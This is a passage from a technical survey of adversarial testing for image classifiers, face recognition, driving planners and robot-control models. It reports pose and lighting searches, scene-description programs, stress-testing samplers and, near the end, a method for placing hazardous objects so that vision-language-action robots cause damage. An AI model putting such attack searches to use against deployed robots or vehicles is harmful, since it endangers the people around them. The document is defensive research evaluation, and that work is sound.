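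The 97% figure depends on the range of poses the researchers chose. They also drew the distance at random, and a range with fewer distant objects would have given a lower figure. The figure includes every pose the model failed on, even any in which people couldn't recognise the object. People can easily recognise the object in many of the failures the paper shows, but 97% is an upper limit on the rate of such failures.

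These objections apply less to a second test. Alcorn and colleagues started with 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. For a typical object, a change of only 8 degrees in pitch, 9 in roll or 10 in yaw was enough to cause an error. A sideways shift of two pixels could also be enough. A person who recognises a fire engine will normally still recognise it when it is tilted by 8 degrees.

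Pose seems to be the main cause of the errors. Balls look much the same from every side, and the error rate for three soccer balls was only 4% to 5%. A volleyball and a ping-pong ball had error rates of 47% and 48%, but many of those errors were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball.

The researchers also tested other models on poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. AlexNet, an older classifier, failed on 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 on 99.4%. The AlexNet result is little evidence that it shares Inception-v3's weak poses, because it also failed on 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, does share many of them. On the 13 objects that it could label, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, against 19% of those that Inception-v3 got right.

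### Random search against gradients

Alcorn and colleagues compared three searches on the harder task of finding a pose that produces a specific wrong label. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often. Every search began with 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 distances, and then had 100 steps.

| Search | Runs that produced the chosen label (median) | Highest probability for that label (median) |
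|---|---|---|
| Random | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Finite differences did best per step, but each step took 18 renders, compared with one for random search, because the researchers described the pose with nine numbers (two for each angle). One finite-difference run therefore used about as many renders as five random runs. If each random run has a 78% chance of success, at least one of five will almost always succeed. Random search was thus at least competitive at finding the label, although finite differences reached higher confidence.

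The differentiable renderer did worse than random search. Its gradients were noisy, and it was several orders of magnitude slower than the ordinary renderer. Alcorn and colleagues warn that its lighting and image quality differed slightly from the ordinary renderer's, so its 32% isn't strictly comparable with the other figures.

### Are strange poses a fair test?

Most photographs of buses show them upright, from the side or the front. Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs in an object's class for the closest matches to its misclassified renders, and found nothing similar. A classifier that was never trained on an upside-down bus has to extrapolate, and one could argue that its failure is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how it performs in normal use. Alcorn and colleagues call the task of classifying an arbitrary pose "ill-posed".

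Buses do overturn, and a self-driving car has to cope when they do. To check that the failures weren't limited to renders, the researchers collected 150 misclassified photographs from the internet and posed their 3D models to match. The classifier failed on 98.3% of the renders matched to unusual-looking photographs, and on about 55% of those matched to photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures. The renders therefore reproduced failures on strange poses much better than other failures. But the classifier fails on nearly all strange renders, so the 98.3% figure is weak evidence that a render can predict the result for a particular photograph.

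Madan and colleagues responded differently, by removing the need to extrapolate. They rendered about half a million images of objects in 11 categories, with 40 3D models per category and 1,000 images per model. Every object had the same plain surface. They randomly varied the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view, along with one to four coloured lights, and trained seven networks on these images. They then limited the search to the same ranges of camera and lighting settings used in training.

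Starting from new images that a network got right, they ran CMA-ES on the camera or the lights. For each network they used 20 starting images and repeated the test ten times. The size of a change is a percentage of the parameters' range:

| Network | Accuracy on random images | Camera search succeeded | Average camera change | Light search succeeded | Average light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
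| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeIT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeIT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

These networks weren't very accurate to begin with. ResNet18 gets a quarter of random images wrong, so we should expect a search to find failures somewhere in the range. But the failures were surprisingly close to images that the network got right. Even the two networks built to tolerate small shifts of the picture failed after small movements of the camera.

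I think this answers the objection about missing training data but not the one about human recognition.

The objects had no texture, the camera could be at any angle, and the lights could be any colour, so people might find some of the starting images hard too. But a person who recognises the object in the starting image should still recognise it after a 1% or 2% change.

The failures also had no visible pattern. Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of misclassified images and found errors everywhere, not only at unusual angles or with the object upside down. Each failure is an adversarial example, but the failures don't amount to a blind spot because nobody could describe a group of them in words. Alcorn's classifier did have describable weaknesses, such as poor performance on distant objects, and its training photographs covered poses unevenly. Uneven training data may cause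 failures to cluster in ways a person can describe.

Madan and colleagues suspect that failures lie close to correctly classified points because most points in a space with many dimensions are near a boundary between classes. If the network places the boundary slightly wrong, it makes mistakes near most of the points it gets right. They tested this on artificial points drawn from two separate boxes. Networks with more than 99% accuracy still had failures near almost every correct point until the training set became very large. Avoiding this took nearly 100 times as much data in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions ten million points weren't enough. They couldn't plot the boundary for images of objects, so the evidence for those is indirect.

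They also applied the search to ImageNet photographs, using a model that generates slightly shifted views of a single picture, and found failures for a ResNet18 and CLIP. They excluded generated views that were blurry. Madan and colleagues (2025) report similar findings for Co3D, another collection of natural images.

### Learning to test face recognition

A search over faces has many more parameters. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) tests networks that decide whether two pictures show the same person. The simulator renders two pictures of one invented person, so the right answer is always yes. The network scores the pair for similarity and answers yes if the score is above a threshold. The search varies 62 parameters: 30 for the shape of the head, 30 for the skin and two for the direction the head points.

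The search uses reinforcement learning. Its policy, the rule that proposes new faces, is a bell-shaped cloud with a fixed width and a movable centre. In each round the program draws some faces ρ, gives each a reward R that is higher the closer the network comes to rejecting the pair, and moves the centre along the average of

∇ log π(ρ) · ( R(ρ) − β ),

where π(ρ) is the policy's probability density at ρ and β is a baseline reward. For a bell-shaped cloud, ∇ log π(ρ) points from the centre to the sample. The centre therefore moves towards faces that did better than the baseline and away from those that did worse. CMA-ES works similarly but also changes the shape of the cloud.

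Ruiz and colleagues gave the policy 100 runs of up to 200 rounds on each of four networks. They compared it with random optimisation, also with 100 runs, and with 1,000 independent draws from either a uniform or a normal distribution:

| Network | Failures in 1,000 uniform draws | Failures in 1,000 normal draws | Random optimisation: successful runs out of 100 | Policy: successful runs out of 100 |
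|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 51 |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 2 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0 | 2 | 4 | 42 |

The policy clearly beats random optimisation. Its advantage over independent draws is much less certain, because a run can use up to 200 rounds, while a draw is a single face. On the first network, the policy found 51 failures in 12,587 rounds, or one every 247 rounds. Uniform sampling found one failure in 1,000 draws, which is too few to support Ruiz and colleagues' conclusion that the policy is far more efficient. Normal sampling did better than the policy, with one failure every 143 draws. On the third network, normal sampling needed about 43 draws per failure, while the policy needed more than 100 rounds, since its 34 unsuccessful runs alone used 6,800. The normal draws were spread widely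 enough to produce more extreme faces, which may explain their success but may also make some faces less realistic.

The same team tested whether simulated faces can reveal a weakness caused by real training data. They trained one network without photographs of faces turned far to one side, a second without photographs of faces turned far to the other side, and a third on all the photographs. When they turned simulated heads from side to side, each of the first two networks fell furthest behind the third on the side missing from its training data. The experiment resembles the planted blind spots of Plumb and colleagues and is good evidence that a simulator can expose a real gap. However, the researchers already suspected that this angle mattered and simply varied it, so the experiment doesn't test the learned search.

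Ruiz and colleagues also tried to expand a single failure into a region of failures, which is closer to a blind spot than a single face is. Starting from the failing parameters, the program tests the neighbouring points on a grid, then the neighbours of each new failure, until successes surround the region. They tried this with two parameters and found a region for one of the four networks. With all 62 parameters, each point would have 124 neighbours, and a region could contain far too many points to test.

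### Searching for a range of viewpoints

*ViewFool* (Dong et al., 2022) searched for a distribution of bad viewpoints from the start. It rendered real objects with neural radiance fields and, as VIAT later did, rewarded wider distributions. It used a distribution partly because nobody can place a real camera at one exact viewpoint, so a failure that disappears when the camera moves slightly would be hard to reproduce.

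ViewFool's distribution has only one bell-shaped peak. Ruan and colleagues point out that an object can have several separate groups of bad viewpoints, which one peak can't represent. VIAT therefore uses 15 clusters.

### Pixels against scene parameters

Two groups used gradients to change scene parameters, and one of them also attacked the pixels of the same images. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained two classifiers on rendered objects from 55 categories and attacked 233 images that both classified correctly. They also attacked IEP, an early model that answers questions about rendered scenes of simple shapes. A differentiable renderer let them change the lighting, material or surface normals (the direction the surface faces at each point). Each attack had up to 120 steps, and no pixel could change by more than 18 on the 0 to 255 scale.

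| Model | Pixels | Surface normals | Lighting | Material | All three scene properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 89.3% | 29.6% | 18.9% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.6% | 88.4% | 14.2% | 3.4% | 94.9% |
| IEP | 96.3% | 83.7% | 48.7% | 8.3% | 90.7% |

Pixel attacks succeeded most often and changed the image least. Changing surface normals, lighting and material together succeeded nearly as often, but changed the image three to four times as much on average. Most of that success came from the surface normals, which the attack could alter separately at every pixel. Such a change is almost as local as a pixel attack, and it needn't match any object someone could build. Lighting and material affect many pixels at once, and attacks on them usually failed.

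The gap between the pixel attack and the scene search was much wider with Blender, a renderer that gives no gradients. Zeng and colleagues used finite differences to search 14 parameters for the light and for the object's rotation, position and colour. The pixel attack fooled AlexNet on 99 of 102 images, while the scene search fooled it on 14. For ResNet-34, the numbers were 102 and 6. Both methods had 500 steps for AlexNet and 200 for ResNet-34. On 100 images with questions for IEP, the pixel attack succeeded on 66 and the scene search succeeded on 22, each within 500 steps.

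This result is compatible with that of Alcorn and colleagues, who found failures in almost every part of the pose space. Zeng and colleagues penalised any visible change to the picture, so their scene search could turn an object only slightly, while Alcorn's could turn it upside down. Zeng's results show that pixel search is much better at fooling a model with a picture that looks the same, but they don't show that scene failures are rare.

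The scene search does give more useful information when it succeeds. Zeng and colleagues could switch groups of parameters on and off to see which ones mattered. In one case, rotation had little effect by itself but a large effect when combined with a change of colour. They also tried to reproduce successful pixel attacks by changing the scene. AlexNet still gave the wrong label in only 8 cases, and in most of the others it gave the correct one. Pixel attacks mostly find images that no plausible change to the scene would produce, at least with that renderer.

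Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) made the gradient search faster in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. Their renderer calculates exact derivatives for lighting and shape under simplifying assumptions, such as matt surfaces and distant lights. It ignores changes in which parts of the object are visible, which is reasonable only for very small movements. The search usually needed fewer than ten steps and took a few seconds, whereas they quote an average of 12 minutes for Zeng's method. They described the light with 147 numbers and gave each object more than 10,000 movable points.

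Lighting that fooled one ResNet also fooled four other networks between 43.5% and 81.2% of the time, and altered shapes did so between 40.1% and 71.1% of the time. Lighting chosen to fool the network from five camera angles worked on 64.2% of all the views tested, but altered shapes worked on only 3.6%. A shape that fools the network from only one angle is of little use to an attacker who can't control the camera's position. Alcorn and colleagues argue that moving the surface by tiny amounts has much the same effect as repainting it.

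Liu and colleagues did one test with a real camera. They trained networks on small photographs plus 100 rendered images, then photographed oranges under 500 patterns of projected light. Accuracy on the orange photographs was 4.6% without the renders, 40.4% with randomly lit renders and 65.8% with renders under adversarial lighting. Searching for adversarial lighting helped, but random lighting accounted for more than half of the gain, and the test covered only oranges.

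Gradients through a renderer thus worked best when the scene had thousands of parameters that each affected a small part of the picture. They worked badly for pose and camera position, where a few numbers change the whole picture. Liu and colleagues found it harder to fool a network when they described daylight with only three parameters, and Madan and colleagues report that they turned to CMA-ES because gradient descent worked poorly in their scenes. For a handful of parameters, random sampling is a sensible first method because it takes little compute and measures how common failures are. CMA-ES is useful for finding failures close to a given image.

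The evidence for this advice comes from separate experiments with different objects, models and budgets. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (Venkatesh and colleagues, 2023) found no standard test for robustness to changes in 3D scenes and made a small one from 3D models of traffic signs. Its method alternates between CMA and projected gradient descent, and the paper reports that it beats earlier methods for training robust models.

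### Viewpoint tests of newer models

Newer models still struggle with changes of viewpoint. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can judge how far a task has progressed by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most models did substantially worse when the two came from different camera angles, and small and medium-sized models had the largest drops. Step-by-step reasoning helped little. It modestly improved GPT-5's results when the angles differed, but such gains often came with worse results when the angles matched.

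Renderers also let researchers ask questions whose exact answers are available from the program. Vision-language models do well on some single judgments about rendered objects made of coloured blocks, such as whether an object would fit in a box. But they almost never give the correct number of blocks of every colour, which people find easy.

Average scores can hide differences between kinds of object. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for other models to use, as the difference between viewpoints grows. DINOv3 was generally the best, but it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands when the viewpoints differed most. A search for blind spots should produce descriptions like "coat racks from a very different angle".

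Some of the most systematic tests involve vision-language-action models, which control a robot based on images and instructions. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) moves a simulated camera around a robot from −90 to 90 degrees in five-degree steps. At camera positions not used in training, the model GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 28.4% of attempts, and the paper's new method, CamVLA, raised this to 38.4%. On a block-sliding task, CamVLA raised the success rate of another model, π0, from 18.3% to 44.5%. *G$^3$VLA* (2026) trains on 16 camera positions and tests on eight others. Adding geometric information to π0 raised its success rate by 3.0 percentage points at the familiar positions and by 6.4 at the new ones.

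These tests all use viewpoints fixed in advance. A fixed grid is enough for a single angle, since 37 camera positions cover the half-circle in steps of five degrees and an adaptive search could skip very few of them. With more parameters, a grid soon becomes impractical, and the older experiments suggest that small changes between grid points can also matter.

A tester also has to check that the model fails because of the viewpoint and not because the object looks artificial. *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025) asked vision-language models to describe objects seen from above and then 3D-printed copies of them. The best model, Qwen 2.5 VL, scored 1.43 for the real objects and 0.60 for the copies on CIDEr, which measures how closely a description matches ones written by people. The copies' different colours and materials were enough to more than halve the score. Testing ordinary views of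 each rendered object first, as Alcorn and colleagues did, helps to separate the two causes.

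## Scenario programs and closed-loop simulators for driving and robots

A road scene has many more parts than a single bus against a background, and most random arrangements are useless as tests. Twelve cars placed at random would overlap or face sideways. A car also acts on what it detects, so one misread image may do no harm, and the car can still crash after a correct reading if it plans badly. Researchers have therefore built languages for describing plausible scenes. They have also built closed-loop simulators, in which the system's actions change its next input.

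What a tester can learn from a failure depends on the system's inputs and outputs. A detector that only draws boxes around objects in images can fail only at perception, and a planner that receives the true positions of all road users can fail only at planning. A system that turns camera images directly into a path can fail at either, and the tester can't tell which from the crash alone.

### Programs that describe scenes

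*Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a programming language of the same name. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Each run draws one scene from the distribution, and a simulator renders it. A program of about 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic.

A program for "a badly parked car" amounts to four instructions:

1. Put the camera in a car at a random point on the road, facing the way the traffic flows.
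2. Pick a random point on the part of the kerb that the camera can see.
3. Pick an angle between 10 and 20 degrees, to the left or right with equal probability.
4. Put a second car half a metre from the chosen point, turned by that angle from the direction of the road.

Scenic fills in the rest, such as the car's model and colour, at random. It discards any scene in which objects overlap, lie outside the map or are out of the camera's view. The tester can add requirements, or ask for one to hold in at least half of the scenes. The longer version of *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that reasonable programs needed at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds, to produce a valid scene.

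People usually collect a set of failures first and describe it afterwards, but Johnson and colleagues found that they struggle to describe it correctly. With Scenic, a person has to think of the description first, and the program can then generate any number of new images to check it.

### Weaknesses of a car detector

The main case study tested perception alone. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet, a detector for self-driving cars, on 4,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, each showing one to four cars. They then wrote more specific programs for good and bad conditions. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of cars it finds.

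| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights the detector still found the cars, but it drew more wrong boxes. The test changed the time and the weather together, so it can't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain.

A second experiment dealt with cars that partly hide one another. The detector was first trained on 5,000 images that other researchers had collected by letting the game's own drivers roam. Its precision on overlapping cars was 62.8%. Replacing 250 of those images with images of overlapping cars from a Scenic program raised this to 68.9%, averaged over eight training runs, and left performance on the original kind of image unchanged.

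The third experiment started from a single failure, a picture of one car in which the detector reported three. The researchers wrote programs that held most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and drew 150 images from each. Precision was 50.5% when only the background changed, 62.8% after small changes to the car's position and angle, and 80.3% when the car's model and colour changed. Further rounds of testing suggested that the detector had trouble with cars close to the camera. Replacing a tenth of the original training images with new pictures of close cars raised precision on the general test from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell by about one point. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed picture instead lowered precision to 78.7%.

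The evidence that the repair worked is stronger than the evidence for what caused the original failure. None of the programs varied colour alone, so colour may explain part of that failure. Both training and testing used images from the game, so the results don't show whether the detector would have the same weaknesses on real roads.

### Turning a requirement into a number

Scenic by itself samples scenes without using the results to choose new ones. VerifAI, a toolkit that works with Scenic, adds falsification. It runs a scene in a simulator, checks whether the system met a stated requirement, and can use the outcome to choose the next scene.

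The tester writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within some time. VerifAI converts the result of each run into a robustness value ρ, which falls below zero when the system violates the requirement. Take the requirement that a car always stays more than 2 metres from a pedestrian. If d(t) is the distance between them at time t, then

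ρ = min over t of ( d(t) − 2 ).

Here are three runs with invented numbers, in which the pedestrian steps into the road at different moments:

| Car's distance when the pedestrian steps out | Closest approach | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 6.0 m | 4.0 |
| 28 m | 2.6 m | 0.6 |
| 16 m | 1.5 m | −0.5 |

A pass-or-fail test would give the first two runs the same result, but ρ shows that the second came much closer to failure. To combine two requirements with "and", VerifAI takes the smaller of their values. For "eventually", it takes the largest value over time instead of the smallest.

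A sampler then picks the next scene. The cross-entropy sampler splits the range of each parameter into equal buckets and shifts probability towards buckets that have produced failures. Suppose the pedestrian can step out when the car is between 10 and 50 metres away, and four buckets start with a probability of 25% each. In a simple version of the update, each failure in the 10-to-20-metre bucket multiplies all four probabilities by 0.9, then adds 0.1 to that bucket's probability. This raises it to 32.5% after one failure and 74% after ten.

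The sampler does this separately for each parameter, so it can miss combinations. If crashes happen only when a fast car meets an early pedestrian or a slow car meets a late one, no single bucket for speed or timing stands out.

### A planner that turns into the wrong lane

Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI to test an agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent had no perception system, so every failure came from planning or control. It had to turn right at a junction while another car ran a red light, and stay more than 5 metres from that car. The program varied the junction, the other car's speed and when the agent's light turned green.

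The agent broke the rule in about 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and 17% of 2,000 on another. It failed most often at junctions of four-lane roads with a turning radius of about 6.5 metres, where both cars often merged into the same lane at the same time. This blind spot in the planner is specific enough to describe and test again, as the researchers did. They have also tested another driving system, Apollo, on a real track.

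### More failures or more varied ones

*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared three samplers on seven common kinds of dangerous situation, with 30 minutes of simulation for each. A violation occurred when the centres of two vehicles came within 5 metres of each other. The cross-entropy sampler found the most violations, but they were less varied. The Halton sampler, which spreads its tests evenly over the space and ignores earlier results, found the fewest.

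The third, a multi-armed bandit sampler, came close to cross-entropy in the number of violations and found more varied ones. For each parameter it picks the bucket with the highest value of

μ + √(2 ln t / T),

where μ measures how often the bucket has produced violations, T is the number of tests in it so far, and t is the number of tests overall. As in DeepGame's tree search, the second term favours options that the program has rarely tried. For an estimate of how often the system fails, Viswanadha and colleagues used only the Halton sampler, because the other two are adaptive.

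They also let the tester rank several requirements, for instance putting collisions above traffic rules. In one test, five cars approached a junction and the tested car had to keep its distance from each. The cross-entropy sampler found no failures when a run counted as one only if the car came too close to all five. Giving credit for each broken rule lets the search improve before it reaches such a rare case. A sampler that did this, with the rules in order of priority, found runs that broke four rules, and with five simulations running in parallel it found runs that broke all five. Without the priorities, the corresponding numbers were three and four.

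### Bounds on how often a system fails

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond falsification by computing a lower bound on the probability that a system meets its requirement in scenes from a given Scenic program. It tests the system in random scenes, except those where it can prove the result from stated assumptions.

Their main example is an emergency brake that uses the median of three estimates of the distance to the car ahead, from a radar, a laser and a camera. If two readings are within half a metre of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the third reading is. With the car ahead at 20 metres, readings of 19.8, 20.3 and 35 give a median of 20.3. Vin and colleagues assume the manufacturers guarantee the radar for cars of at least a certain width, and the laser when there is no rain or snow. Both conditions hold in 35% of the scenes, so all the testing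 can go to the other 65%.

After eight hours of simulation, the car was guaranteed to keep its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the system as a whole, both with 99.8% confidence. For a drone flying along a wall, the assumptions covered 53% of the scenes, and the guarantee rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. The maximum failure rate thus fell from 8.45% to 5.41% for the car and from 0.39% to 0.19% for the drone, roughly in proportion to the share of scenes that still needed tests.

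The guarantee holds only for scenes as the program describes them, and only if the assumptions are true. It also gives no information about visual blind spots, because the simulated camera reports the true distance plus a small random error instead of producing images.

### A game against chance

Adaptive stress testing searches over what happens at each moment of a run, not just over its starting conditions. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method to test collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, and researchers have since applied it to cars. It treats a test as a game against chance. Normally, chance decides how a pedestrian moves at each step and how large the sensor errors are. The tester takes over these moves and tries to cause a collision with moves that are as probable as possible. If sₜ is the state of the scene at time t and xₜ is the move, the tester looks for

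max Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) such that the sequence ends in a failure.

Adding the logarithms ranks sequences in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose two sequences lead to a collision. In one, the pedestrian makes three slightly unusual moves, each with a probability of 0.1, so the sequence has a probability of 0.001. In the other, the pedestrian makes one sudden leap with a probability of 0.0001, and everything else is almost certain. The search ranks the first higher because it is ten times as likely.

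The search uses Monte Carlo tree search or reinforcement learning and penalizes any run that ends without a failure. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) tested both methods on a car approaching a crosswalk in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. Reinforcement learning found likelier failures with fewer simulator calls.

The probability model keeps the scenes realistic, so the method depends on that model's accuracy. If the model makes running pedestrians too improbable, the search will undervalue crashes with them. Finding the most likely failure also doesn't measure the overall risk, since thousands of unlikely failure sequences can together be more probable than the most likely one. The method models perception only as sensor error, so it mainly tests planning.

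### Simulators that generate the camera's view

Testing a system that drives from images requires realistic pictures wherever the car goes. Some simulators reconstruct a recorded street in 3D and render it from new positions. These pictures look right near the recording car's path but become blurred or incomplete farther away. Newer simulators use a video model to generate the pictures instead.

Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, trained such a model on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. (The Waymo World Model is of the same general kind.) It works in a loop with a driving policy, the program that decides how the car moves:

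1. The policy looks at the latest frames and plans a path.
2. The simulator moves the car along that path, moves the other road users, and draws a plain map of the lanes with a box for each road user.
3. The video model turns this map, the earlier frames and a text description of the weather and light into the next frames.

A single-camera version produces 68 frames per second on one high-end GPU. The text description lets a tester add snow to a recorded street without recording it again.

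Basant and colleagues compared OmniDreams with NuRec, a reconstruction-based simulator, by changing only the source of the images. Four policies drove for 20 seconds in each of 501 scenes. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order by total collisions and departures from the road, and the researchers conclude that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world.

The evidence for that is thin. Three of the four policies are the same model with four, two or one of its cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The comparison counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path, where NuRec works best and a generator is least needed. Further from the path, OmniDreams scored much better on a measure of how closely videos resemble real ones, but a realistic video can still show the wrong thing. Two simulators can also give the same ranking but produce crashes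 in different scenes, and for finding blind spots, a scene-by-scene match would matter more than the ranking.

Generated images also complicate the test oracle. If the map contains a pedestrian but the video model doesn't draw one, a policy that drives on has made no perception error. The researchers can also paint an unusual object, such as an animal, into the first frame and let the model animate it. The map then has no box for the animal, so the simulator needs another way to detect a collision with it.

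The test with fewer cameras helps separate perception from planning. The policy had more incidents when it had fewer cameras, so what it could see affected its performance.

Retraining only part of a system can also help show whether its failures come from perception or planning. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) puts cars on a collision course into 3D reconstructions of ordinary recordings and pairs each scene with a manoeuvre that avoids the crash. The researchers used 100 of these scenes, mixed with real driving, to retrain two camera-based driving systems while keeping the perception parts frozen. On a separate closed-loop test, the collision rate of one system, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, so better planning was enough to prevent many of its crashes. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because the researchers kept the version from the point in training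 when closed-loop results peaked. The other system, UniAD, improved only a little, which could mean that its problem lies in perception or that the retraining suited it less well.

### More crashes or more realistic traffic

A search that rewards crashes can always find more by making the other drivers reckless. If another car swerves into the tested car from half a metre away, no system could avoid the crash, so the crash doesn't reveal a blind spot.

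Several groups try to limit this with diffusion models, which learn from recorded traffic to turn random noise into plausible movements over a series of steps. A tester can guide the process by nudging the movements towards a chosen goal, such as a collision. Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, guide it as a game of pursuit and evasion, in which one car chases the tested car and the program alternately improves the moves of each. They measured the effect of stronger guidance in 100 scenes:

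| Guidance | Collisions | Attacker leaves the road | Distance from real driving | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 | 4.2 m/s |
| Medium | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 | 6.1 m/s |
| Strong | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 | 7.8 m/s |

The distance from real driving measures how much the spread of accelerations and jerks differs from that in recordings, with zero meaning a perfect match. Strong guidance produced two and a half times as many collisions as weak guidance and increased the distance by a quarter. The measure averages over all road users and moments, so it can hide a brief and quite implausible swerve.

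Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, guide the attacking car towards where the tested car will be a little later, which leaves the planner some time to react. They picked 25 scenes by hand and made another car brake and cut in. They tested two planners that receive the positions of other road users but no images. The planners caused collisions in 4% of the scenes without an attacker, and in 23% and 26% with one. The planner with the better score in ordinary traffic (84.65 against 80.49) had the worse score under attack (53.96 against 67.29). Their collision rates under attack differ by less than one scene, so the claim that the better planner is more fragile rests on the overall score in a small, hand-picked sample. A clearer finding is that both planners only braked and never tried to steer around the other car.

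*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes only the starting positions and destinations, not how the cars drive. Recorded scenes are often too quiet to be useful. In the Waymo dataset used in the paper, the recording car never moves in 20% of the clips, and in 30% nobody else is within 10 metres at the start. The paper's generator, AdvScene, adds one car to a scene. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for near misses and collisions and penalties for cars that start off the road, overlap with others or crash into the tested car within the first second. Another penalty keeps the generator close to its original version, which imitated real traffic.

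The tests covered 12 combinations of policies for the tested car and the other traffic. All of the policies received the state of the scene directly, so the failures are again in planning. On average, the tested car came within three seconds of a collision in 5.64% of AdvScene's scenes and caused a collision in 0.97%. In the recorded scenes, the figures were 1.26% and 0.15%. SceneControl, an older generator that simply put another car nearby, produced more than twice as many collisions as AdvScene, but the tested car was at fault in only about a tenth of them, compared with almost a quarter of AdvScene's. A crash count is therefore a poor measure of the tested car unless the tester also works out who caused the crashes.

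Much of AdvScene's gain came from requiring the tested car to travel more than 25 metres. This rule raised the rate of near misses from 1.35% to 3.62% before any reinforcement learning, which then added another two percentage points. For one pair of policies, drawing about eight scenes from the original generator and keeping the most dangerous matched AdvScene. The original generator didn't have the 25-metre rule in that comparison, so matching the gain from learning alone would probably take fewer draws. *Where World Models Break* (2026) likewise found that standard search methods stay competitive in simpler spaces.

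AdvScene needs separate training for each combination of policies. Wu, Wei and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the training mainly finds the weaknesses of one policy and doesn't transfer to others. Liu and colleagues' adversarial lighting, by contrast, often fooled networks that the search had never used. If planners differ that much, comparing them on scenes made to defeat one of them is unfair, because that planner will look worse than the rest. Scenes from a program not fitted to any planner are a fairer basis for comparison, even if they contain fewer crashes.

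### Dangerous objects in a robot's path

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, apply adaptive search to vision-language-action models that control robot arms. They add a single hazardous or fragile object to a simulated scene and leave the instruction unchanged. The search works as follows:

1. Record the robot doing its task without the object, and find the places where its gripper travels, grasps things or moves back and forth.
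2. Put the object in one of these places, and check that the task is still possible.
3. Run the robot. If it does the specified kind of damage, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the point on the gripper's path that came closest to the object, or the nearest point at which the gripper closed.
5. Move the object a short way towards that point, halve the step if the new position is physically impossible, and go back to step 3.

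For example, if the gripper passed 6 centimetres to the left of a glass, the search might move the glass 4 centimetres to the left. This black-box search adjusts only one position on a flat surface, so ten rounds are usually enough.

The robots did the specified damage in 64.9% to 95.5% of attempts, depending on which of six models controlled them. Damage from a single unsafe action was the easiest to produce, with an average rate above 95%. The average was 88.9% for harm that builds up through repetition and 66.1% for harm that requires two events in a particular order. In most of the unsafe runs, the robot completed its task or at least handled the right objects, so the model hadn't simply stopped working.

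Realism here means that a safe way to do the task still exists. Zhang and colleagues check this when they first place the object and assume it stays true as the object moves. The success rates are not estimates of how often such accidents would happen in a kitchen, because nobody there moves the glass towards the robot's hand.

The results also don't show whether a failure came from perception or planning, because the models turn images directly into movements. A robot that knocks over a glass may not have recognised it, or may never have learned to avoid obstacles. In some scenes, the robots moved toward the added object instead of the one named in the instruction, which looks more like a failure to match words to objects than to steer around an obstacle.

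OpenVLA had the lowest damage rate, but it was also the weakest at ordinary tasks and completed only 53.7% of the longer ones. A robot that often fails to reach the right place has fewer chances to knock over objects there, so a higher damage rate doesn't necessarily mean a worse model.

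## Tests made by image generators, image search and questioning models

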